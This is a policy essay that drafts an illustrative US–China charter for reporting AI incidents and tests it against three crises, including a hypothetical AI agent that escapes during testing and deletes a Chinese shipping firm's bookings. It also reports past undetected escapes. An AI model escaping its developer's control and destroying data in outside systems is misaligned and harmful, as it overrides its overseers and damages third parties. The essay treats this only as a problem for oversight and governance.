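### A model charter, as an illustration

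No government or company has proposed the charter below. It is an illustration, and negotiators could reasonably change every number in it.

1. **Posts.** The United States and China each appoint a Commissioner who can speak for the government and a Deputy who can evaluate frontier models. The Deputy fills any vacancy the same day.
2. **Developers.** A company joins through its home government when its best model comes within a tenth of the leading score on agreed tests. It keeps an engineer on call at all hours. A buyer inherits these duties, and a company that falls behind keeps them for two years.
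3. **Secretariat.** Six staff in a third country record what each side sends and when. The governments pay two years in advance.
4. **Scheduled exchange.** On the 15th of January, April, July and October, each side sends its counts of incidents and near misses by type, its testing methods and its current contacts for each company. A side with nothing to report says so. The secretariat releases both returns together and publishes whether they arrived. Returns omit chip numbers, model designs and working attack methods.
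5. **Meetings.** The Commissioners meet within 30 days of each exchange, by video if necessary, and classify at least one past incident together.
6. **Urgent calls.** A developer tells its Commissioner within four hours of suspecting a listed event, and the Commissioner calls the other side within two more. The events are an agent entering outside systems beyond its developer's control, theft of frontier model weights, and serious help with a weapon of mass destruction. Written facts follow within 24 hours. Either Commissioner can also ask whether an intrusion came from the other side's developers, and must receive a first answer within six hours.
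7. **Use.** Recipients use the information only to protect people and systems. A notice is not an admission of fault, and neither government penalises a developer for sending one promptly.
8. **Disagreements.** Either side can ask three engineers from an agreed list to report on the facts within 14 days. They do not assign blame.
9. **If meetings stop.** The secretariat, the scheduled exchange and the urgent calls rest on a separate agreement and continue. Either side may send its messages through an embassy.
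10. **Changing and leaving.** The Commissioners review the tests and the list of events every January, and the old versions apply until they agree on new ones. A government can leave on twelve months' notice.

### An agent harms a foreign firm

Suppose an AI agent escapes while an American developer is testing it, enters the network of a shipping company in Ningbo and deletes the company's bookings. The company knows only that it has been hacked, so it calls the police.

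The inquiry in clause 6 helps first, because it lets China's Commissioner ask whether the intruder belongs to an American developer. The American Deputy can then ask every engineer on call under clause 2, and a first answer would arrive on Saturday. By comparison, OpenAI's announcement about the attack on Hugging Face came five days after Hugging Face's own.

The charter could fail here, because the developer may not know the answer. OpenAI missed signs of earlier escapes for weeks. If the developer confidently said "no" on Saturday and then "yes" on Wednesday, that might look more like a lie than silence would have. The first answer should therefore state which systems the engineers have checked and which they haven't.

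Once the developer finds the cause, clause 7 gives its lawyers less reason to delay sending the written facts. Chinese investigators can compare those facts with the shipping company's logs. Two years of returns under clause 4 would also make it easier to believe that the incident was an accident. If the accounts differ, clause 8 provides a panel. But the panel would need detailed logs, which might reveal how the model works, and the developer could refuse to hand them over. The charter does nothing to compensate the shipping company, which would have to sue.

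The charter fails almost completely if the agent runs on an openly released model. Anyone could have downloaded it, so the original developer would have no logs and neither Commissioner would know whom to ask. This gap is serious because most leading Chinese models are open.

### A rupture over Taiwan or chip exports

Suppose Washington announces a large arms sale to Taiwan in early October, and Beijing cancels the autumn meeting. Clause 9 keeps the 15 October exchange legally separate from the meeting, so China could send its return without appearing to back down. It could also send the return through an embassy, as India did with flood warnings in 2025. Because the secretariat releases both returns together, China would not receive the American return if it withheld its own.

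Under that last rule, one refusal also ends the exchange for both sides, which is roughly how the New START data exchange stopped. The rule protects the exchange only if China wants the American figures. Publishing missed dates may not help either, since China has often wanted the world to notice when it cancels talks.

Urgent calls might continue a little longer. Elmgren and Koh note that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the embassy bombing of 1999 and the Hainan collision of 2001. Under the charter, a Commissioner's office, rather than a minister, would take the call, so answering would be less of a political gesture. But in a bad enough crisis, Chinese officials might still need permission to answer.

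A dispute over chips would test different clauses. Because the returns omit chip numbers, American officials could not use them to find out whether export controls were working, which gives China one less reason to stop filing them. The charter also keeps the Commission out of the trade talks, where the present dialogue takes place. But it doesn't stop Beijing from offering its January return in exchange for chips. Elmgren and Koh think the best protection is for both governments to see roughly equal risks, and a charter can't create that.

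The charter also does not cover military AI. An article in Lawfare argues for a hotline that covers both civilian and military systems, while Elmgren and Koh want civilian agencies in charge because military channels are especially vulnerable to politics. China's record of cancelling military talks supports their view. The drawback is that if an AI-guided drone misfired near Taiwan, officers on both sides would have to use the defence line, which needs two days' notice.

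### A developer falls out with its own government

The third crisis has a recent precedent. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with extra safeguards. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to both models, and the company withdrew Fable from the public, as MacCarthy and Schonander describe. By mid-July the government had lifted the restrictions on Fable but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users.

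If a quarrel like this went further and the White House told officials to stop dealing with the company, Clause 2 would help somewhat, because membership depends on test scores, so the government couldn't expel a developer for being out of favour. Clause 6 would still require the developer to report listed events to the Commissioner, but the Commissioner works for the same government and might have orders not to answer.

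Letting the company report directly to the secretariat would avoid this. But an American company would then be sending sensitive warnings to a body half controlled by China during a fight with Washington, and officials might well call that a breach of export rules. A second recipient inside the United States would be safer. California's Office of Emergency Services, for example, already receives incident reports, but it has no authority to call Beijing.

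An export order could also block a notice by accident. If it barred foreigners from receiving technical information about a model, the Commissioner might be unable to send China the written facts that clause 6 requires. *Sovereign by necessity?* recommends that developers keep access open for allied cyber agencies and emergency responders even when a government cuts off everyone else. The American government could write a similar exception for incident notices into its export rules, but would have to do so before a dispute began.

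The developer might instead be the one to stop reporting, perhaps to pressure Washington over a new law. The charter sets no penalty for this, and California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be small for a large developer. An employee could still report a serious danger to the authorities, but probably not within four hours.

A Chinese developer's quarrel with Beijing would be even harder to detect, because the company would probably not sue or complain in public. The next return might list one fewer contact, and the American Commissioner could not tell whether the company had fallen behind or lost the government's favour.
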